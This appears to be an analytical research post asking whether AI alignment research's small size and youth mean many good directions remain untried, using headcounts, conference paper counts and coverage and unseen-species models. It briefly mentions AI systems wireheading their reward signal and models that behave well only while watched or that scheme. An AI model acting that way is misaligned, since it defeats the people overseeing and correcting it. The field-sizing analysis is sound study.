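# Field size and youth as predictors of how many good alignment research directions remain unexplored

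## The argument from a small, young field

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, including systems that may become more capable than the people who supervise them. Some researchers work on training methods, some on tests for deceptive or dangerous behaviour, some on interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), and a smaller number on mathematical theory. A researcher who has an idea and finds nobody working on it has to work out why. Others may have looked at the idea and rejected it, or nobody may have tried it.

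It is hard to find out which, because researchers often drop an idea without writing up why, and there is no register to consult. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) proposes a live database of interventions in AI safety, showing how many people work on each and how much time they spend on it, because its author could not find one.

A popular argument favours "nobody ever tried it", on grounds that have nothing to do with the idea itself. Alignment research is so small and so new, the thought goes, that it cannot have got round to most things. In steps:

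1. Few people have worked on alignment.
2. Most of them have worked on it only briefly.
3. The space of possible ideas is large.
4. So most directions are untried, and many good ones remain.

The number of researchers in the field and how long they have worked in it limit how much work the field can have done. The natural unit is the researcher-year, one person working full time on research for one year. Whether a given number of researcher-years is a lot depends on how many directions there were to try.

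An "idea" can be anything from a whole programme to a changed setting in an experiment, so the argument needs more precise terms. A *research direction* is a line of work distinct enough from others that trying it reveals little about whether they would succeed. Forty variants of one training method count as a single direction. The *idea space* is the set of all directions researchers could pursue with present knowledge and tools. A direction has had a *serious try* once somebody has done enough work on it to learn whether it is promising. A passing mention or a weak attempt does not count. *Coverage* is the share of the idea space that has had at least one serious try. A direction is *good* if competent work on it would make a worthwhile contribution to alignment, which is a much lower bar than solving the problem.

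An idea can therefore be rejected without having been tried. If five people dismissed it over lunch, it has not been seriously tried, whatever its reputation.

### Who makes the argument

In 2023 AE Studio, a software and data science consultancy that puts its profits into research, called the space of plausible alignment directions "vast". It argued that researchers had satisfactorily explored only a small part of that space because the field was probably still "preparadigmatic", meaning that it had not settled on a shared framework of problems and methods. The company listed ten ideas it considered neglected, ranging from reverse-engineering the brain's mechanisms for empathy to training AI systems on feedback read directly from people's brains. Four of the ten were ways of bringing in people, firms or public money rather than research directions. AE Studio also warned that many of its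 guesses might prove ill-conceived.

That statement did not rest on headcount. AE Studio made the connection in an account of its own history, writing that it had joined the field because so few people were actively working on alignment, and immediately afterward claiming that the space of directions is largely unexplored. By then the small numbers were already a familiar talking point. In 2023, people urging more work on alignment compared an estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers with the 30,000 people who had attended a single machine learning conference in 2021. Both figures are now old. Those who used them often drew the hopeful conclusion that, because so little effort had gone into alignment, the lack of a solution was little evidence that none existed.

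A more recent version of the argument counts few people because it defines the field narrowly. *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety, says that almost nobody is directly working on how to align superintelligent AI. It lists the Alignment Research Center, probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. A commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred people" by also counting work on supervising and understanding current models. Both counts can be right, but anyone who uses the narrow one must also count only ideas for aligning superintelligence. Comparing the handful of people who work on superintelligence with every idea that might help with any AI system makes coverage look far lower than it is.

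*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who generally did not believe that current agendas (named research programmes that several people or groups share) cover the space of plausible approaches well. Only about 40% of them had been involved in the field for two years or more. AE Studio, which has a stake in the answer, ran the survey and recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place. The larger difficulty is that respondents could rate a statement about coverage on a five-point scale without having counted what the field has tried, and they had no better record of it than anyone else.

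### Two replies

Critics make two main objections. They argue that researchers find the best ideas first, so the remaining ideas are worse than those already used. They also argue that small fields crowd onto a few agendas. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes most alignment researchers for this, comparing them to someone who searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

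The crowding reply grants that much of the idea space is unexplored but disputes the reason. Suppose a field has 500 researchers. They cover 500 directions if each seriously tries a different one, but only five if they divide themselves among five agendas that are each a single direction. In the second case, another 500 recruits with the same tastes would still leave coverage at five. Someone who knows only that the field has 500 people cannot tell which case applies.

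On its current site, AE Studio calls the space of directions "vast and mostly unexplored" and complains in the same sentence that talent and funding concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas. If this concentration is why directions go unexplored, the field could grow a great deal without filling the gaps. The gaps would still be real, but the field's small size wouldn't explain them, so it would be a poor guide to how many there are.

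### Three conclusions that people run together

"There must be good ideas left" can mean that many directions are untried, that many good directions are untried, or that some particular untried direction is probably good. Each conclusion needs evidence that the one before it does not. A small model in a footnote to AE Studio's 2023 statement helps distinguish them.

Let there be *n* plausible agendas, of which researchers have meaningfully explored *k*. That leaves *n* − *k* unexplored. Give each of these a small probability *p* of being crucial to progress on alignment, and treat the probabilities as independent. The chance that at least one unexplored agenda is crucial is then

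1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If there are 100 unexplored agendas and each has a 1% probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 agendas, it is over 99%. AE Studio concluded that it made sense to try many agendas.

The claim that many directions are untried means, in the model, that *n* − *k* is large. Establishing it requires estimates of the size of the idea space and the number of serious tries the field has made, but no estimate of quality. The claim is fairly weak, because even an old, crowded field has left many things undone that nobody would want to do.

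Even so, a list of ideas holds fewer separate chances than it has entries if some of the ideas would fail together. Three of AE Studio's ten ideas depended on brain-computer interfaces, devices that exchange signals directly with the brain. The company said it had come to doubt that these devices would develop fast enough to enhance human intelligence and help with alignment, as it had once hoped. If they come too late, all three ideas fail. Suppose that the 100 agendas in the example fall into 20 groups of five, and that the agendas in each group succeed or fail together. There are then only 20 chances at 1% each, and the chance that at least one agenda succeeds drops from 63% to 18%. Defining directions so that one's success or failure is little evidence about another's guards against this, but it also makes the idea space smaller than a brainstorm would suggest.

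**Many good directions are untried.** This claim also depends on *p*, the rate at which untried directions turn out to be good. AE Studio chose its 1% for illustration and did not measure it, yet the result depends heavily on it. At one in a thousand, 100 unexplored agendas give less than a 10% chance that any is crucial, and at one in ten thousand the chance is about 1%. The rate for directions that are merely good should be higher than the rate for crucial ones, but nobody knows by how much. A small headcount is evidence about the number of unexplored directions, *n* − *k*, but not about *p*. The success rate of directions already tried is not a reliable substitute, because researchers presumably chose those partly for their promise. That selection gives force to the reply that the best ideas go first.

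A 63% chance of at least one crucial agenda also doesn't show that there are many. The expected number in that example is 100 × 1%, or one.

**This untried direction is probably good.** This conclusion would not follow even if the other two were certain. Suppose there are 1,000 unexplored agendas, each with an independent 1% chance of being crucial. The expected number of crucial agendas is ten, and it is nearly certain that there is at least one, but any particular agenda is still very unlikely to be crucial. Field size is the same for all of them, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

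What a small field can do for a particular idea is to weaken the case against it. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 10% chance of being good before finding out whether anyone works on it. Suppose also that serious tries land on good and bad directions alike, that a serious try always reveals which is which, and that people stay with the good directions and abandon the bad. A bad idea will then have nobody working on it in any case. A good idea will have nobody working on it only if nobody has tried it, and the chance of that is 1 − *c*, where *c* is coverage. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an idea with nobody on it is good is

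0.1(1 − *c*) / [0.1(1 − *c*) + 0.9]

If coverage is 90%, the chance that the idea is good is about 1%, and the researcher should take the silence as a bad sign. If coverage is 10%, the chance is about 9%, and the silence is almost no evidence against the idea. If coverage is zero, the chance is 10%, which was the researcher's starting estimate from the idea's merits. Lower coverage therefore brings the chance closer to that estimate but never above it.

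The assumptions also favor the idea. If people try the likelier directions first, a good idea is more likely than an average one to have been tried already, so the fact that nobody is working on it counts against it more than coverage alone would imply. But a serious try can fail even when the direction is good, for example because a competent team had the wrong tools, so an idea that somebody has tried deserves more credit than the formula gives it.

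So a particular direction has to be justified on its own merits. AE Studio applied this standard in the comments on *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, the LessWrong copy of its 2023 statement. One reader suggested a neglected approach of his own, a language model with separate components for tracking the state of the user and of the other party to a conversation. AE Studio's respondent doubted that the design could compete with leading models or that the structured data it required could be easily collected, and suspected that existing models could deliver many of the same research benefits. When the reader pressed the point, AE Studio replied that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason".

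AE Studio's own list drew a similar response. A commenter thought that training AI systems on brain signals could encourage wireheading, in which a system learns to manipulate its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. AE Studio agreed that this was a concern and replied that the approach would be promising if neural signals carried better information about what people intend. No one in either exchange mentioned how few people work on alignment.

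## How large and how young alignment research is

People who argue from the field's small size often assume that alignment has roughly a few thousand researchers, most of whom arrived after 2020. The claim about arrival dates is well supported. Defensible estimates of the headcount range from about 600 to nearly 4,000, depending on whom they include.

### Counting people

The most detailed headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations that work on technical AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, and used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to estimate the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The compiler described the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The total was about 600 FTEs in technical work at just under 70 organisations, plus about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, the same person had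 estimated 300 in technical work and 100 in the other areas. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

One copy of the count gives 604 technical FTEs, and another gives 620 but lists one organisation, Apart Research, twice. Other errors are larger. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the compiler had counted only the staff of organisations that brand themselves as AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups that do use it. The researcher put the center's own staff at 18 technical FTEs, while the list gives 10. The compiler accepted that the method misses people outside safety organisations.

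Another commenter noticed that the compiler's figures for past years were all higher than in the 2022 version. The commenter reasoned that if this pattern continued, the true current figure was probably 50% to 100% higher than the count, or between 930 and 1,240. However, part of the rise came from a change in how the compiler filled in past years, which makes the extrapolation less reliable.

The 2025 headcount looks low for the big AI companies, with 15 FTEs at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, complained of how few people at these companies work on safety, yet gave a much higher count. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at the same three companies and xAI, with about 200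 of the 373 at OpenAI. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap, since someone who filters abusive chatbot output may well count as safety staff without doing any alignment research. The 2025 headcount has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it includes security firms, a forecasting group and the staff of training programmes.

There is no equally detailed headcount for 2026. An April 2026 overview of hiring in the field found no high-quality estimate of its size more recent than 2023, but reports that between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. These short programmes place newcomers with experienced researchers, and many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

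This won't add 2,000 new alignment researchers, because some people do several fellowships and many leave the field afterwards. Among more than 600 participants and alumni of nine programmes, about a fifth had done at least one other programme. MATS, one of the more prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, and less selective programmes probably retain fewer. Still, if only a quarter of the 2026 graduates stay, they will add 500 to 625 people in one year, about as many as the whole technical headcount of 2025.

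Counting authors avoids the question of who employs them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Of the people who wrote these, 9,634 had written only on safety and 3,792 had a mixed record. Only 1,233 of the safety-only authors had two or more papers. Including mixed authors with two or more brings the total to about 3,560.

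"A few thousand" is therefore a fair estimate of how many people have published on safety more than once. The estimate uses a generous definition of safety, because Roytburg and Miller's category includes robustness and explainability, as Silva notes in *Whose Safety?* (2026). It also doesn't measure how much of their time these people spend on safety.

### Counting papers

Paper counts are a better record than headcounts of when the work was done. In July 2026 a small team released a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. The team used a language model to separate safety papers, meaning work on advanced systems and misalignment, from papers on neighbouring subjects such as fairness, reliability and truthfulness, based on each paper's title and abstract. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of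 the total, as safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety as a percentage of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Most of the safety papers are under three years old, with 91% dating from 2024 or later, compared with 59% of all papers accepted at the same conferences. About 98% of the safety papers date from 2021 or later, but this figure is less informative because the data include only two earlier years, 2019 and 2020, and the conferences grew so fast that 89% of all their accepted papers also date from 2021 or later.

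Silva found a similar rise at ten conferences, seven in machine learning and language processing and three in AI ethics. Safety papers there rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Both classifications used models from the same developer, DeepSeek, and only titles and abstracts, so they could share mistakes. Silva also classified a sample with a model from another family, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics.

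The three-conference dataset also includes a full-text search of its safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. The dedicated organisations have published more every year, but most of the growth has come from people outside them. The search missed an estimated tenth or so of the affiliations, which is far too few to change this result.

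This supports the objection from Berkeley and allows a crude estimate of how much the headcount leaves out. If the 804 papers without a link each took as much work as the 150 with one, the whole field would be about six times as large as its dedicated part, or nearly 4,000 FTEs instead of 620. That is probably too high, because safety organisations put much of their work into preprints, reports and blog posts, which the dataset excludes, while a university group with one safety paper may spend most of its year on something else.

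### From headcount to researcher-years

Coverage depends on how much work people have done over the whole life of the field, and a current headcount doesn't give that directly. It does if one assumes steady growth. Suppose the field has *H* people now and has always grown at a yearly rate *r*. Then *t* years ago it had *H*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ people, and adding up all the past years gives a total effort of

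*H* / ln(1 + *r*)

With 620 people and 21% annual growth, the cumulative total is 620/ln(1.21), or about 3,250 researcher-years. The 2025 workforce would take a little over five years to do that much work.

Under the same assumption, the field would have had about 240 people in 2020 (620/1.21⁵). If all of them stayed, the other 380 of the 620 people in the field in 2025, or 61%, joined after 2020. If some left, the share is higher.

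A larger field has done more work, but not always in proportion to its size, because a field that grew quickly has had less time to accumulate work. The number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the wider field has probably been growing faster than the dedicated organisations. The table gives total researcher-years up to 2025 for three headcounts, at 21% growth and at an illustrative 40%.

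| People in 2025 | 21% yearly growth | 40% yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | 3,250 | 1,800 |
| 1,240 | 6,500 | 3,700 |
| 3,000 | 15,700 | 8,900 |
| Minimum share who joined after 2020 | 61% | 81% |

The premise of "a few thousand researchers, most of whom arrived after 2020" implies roughly 9,000 to 16,000 researcher-years if all of them work full time. Many don't, and counting only dedicated staff gives a figure nearer 3,000.

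The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards, so the steady-growth assumption is inaccurate. For past years, the 2025 headcount assumes that each organisation had been at its present size since it opened. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, which the compiler concedes is probably too many. The total under this assumption is about 3,500 researcher-years. The compiler's 2022 model instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew evenly to its present size, which gives about 2,000 researcher-years for the same list.

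The smooth curve also probably overstates how long people have worked in the field. It puts 240 people in the field in 2020, but the listed organisations that existed by then account for only about 150, even at their present sizes. This suggests that at least three-quarters of the 2025 workforce arrived after 2020. The true share could be somewhat lower, because some people moved from older organisations to newer ones, as Anthropic's founders did from OpenAI.

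All these totals also go out of date quickly. If headcount grows at a steady yearly rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so within a year it is 21% to 40% above the 2025 total, not counting research by AI agents.

### Why youth matters apart from size

Suppose two fields have each had 3,250 researcher-years of work, one from 130 people over 25 years and the other from 3,250 people over one year. Researchers in the older field have had time to finish long projects, follow up on what they found, and learn which promising results did not hold up. Those in the new field have had time for many first projects, but many of them will overlap because everyone started from the same reading list. The new field has therefore probably given fewer separate directions a serious try.

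Alignment is closer to the second field. At 21% yearly growth with no departures, half the workforce would have less than 3.6 years' experience, and at 40% growth half would have about two years or less. Actual experience may be even lower, since most of the researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed had less than two years in the field, although their forum post may have attracted newcomers.

Publication records suggest the same thing. About three-quarters of the authors with any safety work in Roytburg and Miller's data had only one safety paper at the conferences covered. Some of these people will publish again, and others came from elsewhere in machine learning for one project and went back. A first project is often a supervisor's idea, and the April 2026 overview of hiring describes a shortage of senior researchers who can mentor the juniors coming out of fellowships. The number of directions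 tried may therefore be far smaller than the number of newcomers.

Failed ideas also tend to go unreported, because a fellow with a few months to produce something that will lead to a job has little reason to spend two weeks explaining why an idea didn't work. In an older field, people with decades of experience partly make up for this by telling newcomers what has been tried and why it failed. Alignment has few such people, and two of its oldest institutions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded in 2000) and the Future of Humanity Institute (founded in 2005), ended their technical work in 2024, according to the 2025 headcount. It is now hard for an outsider to find out what their researchers tried but never wrote up.

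The field's youth makes it more likely that nobody has tried a given idea, but also makes this harder to check. Because researchers' tenures are short, each researcher-year has probably explored less than it would in a mature field, which supports the view that much is untried. But records are poor, so someone may have seriously tried an idea without publishing a paper on it. A literature search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that an idea is untried than it would be in other fields.

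### Whether the search began before the field did

Critics can reply that alignment research is young only if it is defined narrowly. On this view, decades of machine learning research count as part of the search for alignment directions, so counting from the first safety organisations leaves out most of the relevant work.

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems. Two of them were keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in its training data and letting a system explore without doing damage while it learns. Machine learning researchers had worked on both for years before the paper presented them as safety problems, so a method that an alignment researcher proposes today may be one they already tried and abandoned.

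The field has no agreed boundary. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research literature, found no journal or standard category that defines AI safety research, so it wrote its own definition. That definition is very broad, and under it Robert Bosch, a company best known for car parts, is among the companies with the most safety articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the number of safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023 at about 45,000, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's later figures imply a total of about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024, while the three-conference dataset has 585 safety papers for the same years. Some of that hundredfold gap comes from ETO's coverage of English-language research in every kind of venue, but much of it comes from the definition.

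The broad count also covers work that the headcount of safety organisations leaves out. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 6,772 of the articles, and their yearly output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American authors. The 2025 list of technical safety organisations includes one Chinese research group.

This reply is weaker than the numbers make it seem, because a definition of the field broad enough to include 56,000 articles also includes every idea for making any AI system more dependable, including the systems in cars. The broader definition increases both the amount of past work and the number of possible directions, so the share of directions already explored could be higher or lower.

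An earlier try also has to show whether the direction is promising for alignment. Machine learning researchers were usually testing for something else, such as whether a method ran efficiently or improved accuracy on images. They had no models capable of behaving well only while someone was watching, so they couldn't test whether a method would expose such a model. A good result on their tests therefore doesn't settle whether the method is promising for alignment, though a poor result may still be a good reason to drop it if the method failed for reasons that would apply anywhere.

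Some alignment directions therefore inherit a lot of work from older fields, while others inherit very little. Researchers have been training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs for more than a decade, so anyone who proposes a new defence of that kind for language models should assume that many similar ideas have already failed. People who moved to alignment from machine learning will often know which ones, so a newcomer to the field isn't necessarily a novice. There is much less earlier work on tests for scheming, or on methods for supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. A few thousand researcher-years is a reasonable measure of the search so far in these newer directions, but it leaves out most of the relevant work on defences against misleading inputs.

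## What share of possible directions a given effort can try

In a simple model, the share of possible directions that a few thousand researcher-years can cover depends on how many directions there are and how researchers choose among them.

Let the idea space contain *K* directions, and let researchers make *n* serious tries. Suppose that each try is equally likely to fall on any direction, whatever other researchers have tried. A single try then misses a particular direction with probability 1 − 1/*K*. All *n* tries miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−*n*/*K*) when *K* is large. Every direction has the same chance of being missed, so expected coverage is

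1 − exp(−*n*/*K*)

Dedicated safety organisations had put in roughly 3,250 researcher-years of work by 2025. If a serious attempt takes two researcher-years, which is only a working assumption, they had made about 1,600 attempts. The lowest and highest estimates of total effort, 1,800 and 15,700 researcher-years, would give about 900 and 7,850 attempts.

| Directions in the idea space (*K*) | Coverage with 900 tries | With 1,600 tries | With 7,850 tries |
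|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 15% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 8% |

A better headcount would improve the estimate of the number of tries (the table's columns), but not of *K* (its rows). Anyone who argues that the field is too small to have searched the idea space therefore needs some other reason to think that *K* is large enough. With 1,600 tries, coverage is below half only if *K* is more than about 2,300, and below 10% only if *K* is more than about 15,000. With 7,850 tries, the thresholds are about 11,300 and 74,500.

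The weaker claim that some directions remain is much safer. Even if *K* is only 1,000, the 1,600 tries leave about 200 directions untried, because half of them repeat earlier tries.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The amount of work each try takes matters as much as the number of researchers. If each try takes half a researcher-year, 3,250 researcher-years allow 6,500 tries, which would cover 48% of 10,000 directions. If each try takes five researcher-years, they allow only 650 tries, which would cover 6%. Researchers also spend much of their time developing directions they already know to be promising. If three-quarters of all work goes to this, only about 400 two-year tries remain, and coverage of 1,000 directions falls from 80% to 33%.

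Researchers don't spread their attention evenly, either. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that any given try falls on direction *i*. Expected coverage is then the average, over all directions, of the chance that at least one try hits each:

(1/*K*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose there are 1,000 directions and 100 popular ones attract 90% of the tries. With 1,600 tries, researchers will almost certainly try all 100. The other 900 directions share 160 tries, which reach about 147 of them. Total coverage is 25%, compared with 80% if the tries were spread evenly. Doubling the tries raises coverage to only 37%, compared with 96% if they were spread evenly.

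If tries are independent, expected coverage is highest when attention is divided equally among directions. The percentages in the table are therefore the highest expected coverage that independent tries could achieve for each *K*. Evidence from other fields suggests that attention is unequal. Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that separate researchers fairly often make the same discovery when the idea is known to be big, but much less often otherwise.

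Tries may also depend on one another, for example if researchers check what others have done and avoid repeating it. Avoiding repetition makes little difference until a field has covered much of its space. With no repetition, 1,600 tries would cover 16% of a space of 10,000 directions instead of 15%, but they would be more than enough to cover a space of 1,000.

Copying can greatly reduce the share of directions tried by a field of any size. If tries come in groups of four that follow the same fashion to the same direction, 1,600 tries would cover only as many directions as 400 independent ones, which is 33% of 1,000 directions or 4% of 10,000. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) allows for duplication in a model of economic growth by assuming that *L* researchers make discoveries as if there were only *L*^λ of them, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.75,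 a field of 620 people would make discoveries at the rate of about 124 people whose work never overlapped.

Some directions need several attempts before anyone can tell whether they are promising. If every direction needs two, coverage is the share of directions that receive at least two attempts, which is 1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) exp(−*n*/*K*). With 1,600 attempts, coverage is 48% if there are 1,000 directions but only about 1% if there are 10,000. Requiring a second attempt reduces coverage proportionally much more in a large space because two attempts rarely land on the same direction.

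Other directions become possible only when somebody builds a tool they need. Suppose a field has tried 800 of 1,000 possible directions, and a new tool makes another 1,000 possible. The share tried drops from 80% to 40%, even though the earlier work is still valid. Some abandoned directions may also be worth retrying with the new tool.

### How combining ideas enlarges the space

One reason to expect a large *K* is that researchers can combine existing ideas. In the model of economic growth in *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), researchers pair old ideas, and a pair that works becomes a new idea that they can pair with others.

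In an example from the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, 100 ideas give 4,950 possible pairs, and if 1% of these work, researchers gain 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas they now have give 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those adds another 61 ideas. Growth looks modest for a few rounds, but there are 1.6 million pairs to test in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth.

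Testing pairs takes resources, which can't grow as fast as the number of pairs. At a million dollars per test, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests a year. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn many potential ideas into usable ones. *K* eventually grows faster than *n*, so the share of directions tried can fall even while the field expands.

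*K* depends on which combinations of methods count as directions. Suppose that alignment researchers have 80 basic methods, which form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. If each of 1,600 tries is equally likely to land on any direction, the tries cover practically all directions when only single methods count, 39% when pairs also count, and 2% when triples count as well.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) goes further and counts every possible subset of the available ingredients. Eighty methods have 2⁸⁰ subsets, or about 10²⁴, and even a field a million times as large as alignment would have tried almost none of them. Counted this way, almost every combination is untried in every field, so alignment's small size and youth make no difference.

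Such counts also include many combinations that nobody would want to try. Jones repeats a story in which the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind at a seminar. In the story, George Akerlof, another economist, agreed that the number of combinations was huge but asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream.

Even sensible combinations of methods may not be separate directions. If one of the 80 methods is a lie detector that reads a model's internal state, and it doesn't work, most of the 79 pairs that include it will fail for the same reason. Researchers could then learn a lot about the rest of those pairs by testing one. A pair is a new direction only if its success depends mainly on how the two methods interact, rather than on how well each works alone. If one pair in 20 meets this standard, the 3,160 pairs add only 158 directions, for a total of 238. In that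 case, 1,600 evenly spread tries would almost certainly cover nearly all of them.

Researchers can also reject combinations without trying them. The essay quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations do not even occur to an inventor. If researchers could correctly dismiss 99% of the 85,400 methods, pairs and triples at a glance, their 1,600 tries would cover 85% of the remaining 854. The benefit depends on how well they judge which ideas to dismiss.

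### Estimating the size of the space from repeats

Nobody can count every possible direction, but how often independent tries repeat a direction is evidence of how many there are. If 300 tries produce 300 different directions, there are probably far more than 300. If they keep producing the same 50, there may not be many more that researchers of this kind would think of. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish appear in a later catch.

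In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) applied this method to 1,368 ideas from five groups of students in courses on product development and innovation. The students worked separately, and most contributed five ideas each. Other students then read overlapping lists of the ideas and marked those that were essentially identical. In one set, 290 ideas for products costing less than $50 and aimed at college students included 271 distinct ones. Kornish and Ulrich used these numbers in the coverage formula to estimate *K* at about 2,100 (95% interval 1,300 to 3,300). Their estimates for the five sets ranged from about 1,100 to 2,700.

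They also dropped the assumption that all ideas were equally likely, which raised the estimates by 4% to 10%. The small change is only mildly reassuring, because they assumed that undiscovered ideas varied in popularity in the same way as those already found. There could be many more ideas that students think of so rarely that none appeared in the sample.

How finely Kornish and Ulrich distinguished ideas mattered far more. The table shows their estimates for the 290 product ideas as the groupings became broader. All the estimates allow for some ideas being more popular than others.

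| What counts as one idea | Found in the sample | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially identical ideas | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| Ideas that meet the same specific need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| Ideas in the same general category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

The same students' ideas covered either 12% or 85% of what there was to find, depending on how similar ideas were grouped. Two people could disagree just as sharply about alignment's coverage while agreeing on everything researchers have done. An estimate of *K* for alignment would therefore need a fixed rule for when two pieces of work belong to one direction. If we should learn little about one direction by trying another, each direction has to include more than "essentially identical" ideas.

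Estimates of this kind also depend on who produces the ideas. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) applied the method to product ideas from GPT-4, a language model. They estimated that a basic prompt could yield about 3,700 unique ideas, and one asking the model to work in several steps about 4,700. They warned that these totals measure what a particular technique can find, not how many ideas exist.

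Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found that AI-generated ideas kept covering more of the space of possible ideas as their number rose from 100 to 1,000. They came close to covering as much as human ideas did, but the AI still had difficulty reaching some regions that people had explored. Alignment researchers may have similar blind spots, and a sample of their work would reveal little about directions that people with their training rarely consider. AE Studio and others hope to find some of these directions by looking for neglected approaches.

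### Estimates that allow for unequal attention

Some statistical estimators work even when some directions are more popular than others. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that they can estimate: the chance that the next observation is new, the number of new things that a further search of a given length will find, and the total number of things that exist. Calculating coverage requires the total, which is the hardest of the three to estimate.

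To see how these quantities differ, suppose a random sample of 200 serious tries covers 80 directions. Forty directions appear once, 15 twice, and 25 three or more times.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next try will be on a direction not yet in the sample. It is the number of directions seen exactly once, *f*₁, divided by the number of observations:

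*f*₁/*n* = 40/200 = 20%

This works because a try picked at random from the 200 has a 40 in 200 chance of being the only try of its direction, and such a try would have been new even if it had come last.

This estimate needs no assumption about how many directions exist. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) gives an error bound that depends only on the number of observations, and cites a sharper one by Robbins. Under Robbins's bound, the typical error for 200 observations is at most about seven percentage points.

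The Good–Turing estimate implies an 80% chance that the next try will repeat a direction in the sample. But those directions could be a small fraction of all possible directions if they are the popular ones.

The Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, gives a lower bound on the total. It adds to the number of directions seen, *S*, an estimate of those missed, based on how many appear once (*f*₁) and twice (*f*₂):

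*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 80 + 40²/(2 × 15) ≈ 133

So there are probably at least 133 directions, and the sample contains at most about 60% of them. The bound assumes that the number of tries direction *i* receives follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ. The expected numbers of directions with no tries, one try and two tries are then Σ exp(−λᵢ), Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢ) and Σ λᵢ² exp(−λᵢ)/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number with no tries is at least the square of the expected number with one, divided by twice the expected number with two. The two sides are equal only if all directions are equally popular. When attention is unequal, the true total is larger, and the estimate could miss any number of directions that almost nobody would try.

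The results of a modest increase in effort are easier to forecast. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new directions a second sample of the same size would add by subtracting the number of directions seen an even number of times from the number seen an odd number of times. Suppose 12 of the 25 most-tried directions in the invented sample appear an odd number of times and 13 an even number. Across the whole sample, 52 directions then have odd counts and 28 have even counts, so another 200 tries should turn up about 24 new directions.

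Forecasts like this have a limited range. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky and Suresh, 2015) showed that a modified estimator can work for a population about log *n* times as large as a sample of size *n*, whatever the distribution. The natural logarithm of 1,600 is about seven, so a good record of 1,600 past tries might support a forecast for a field several times larger. Going much further requires an assumption about how common the rare directions are, as Eriksson explains.

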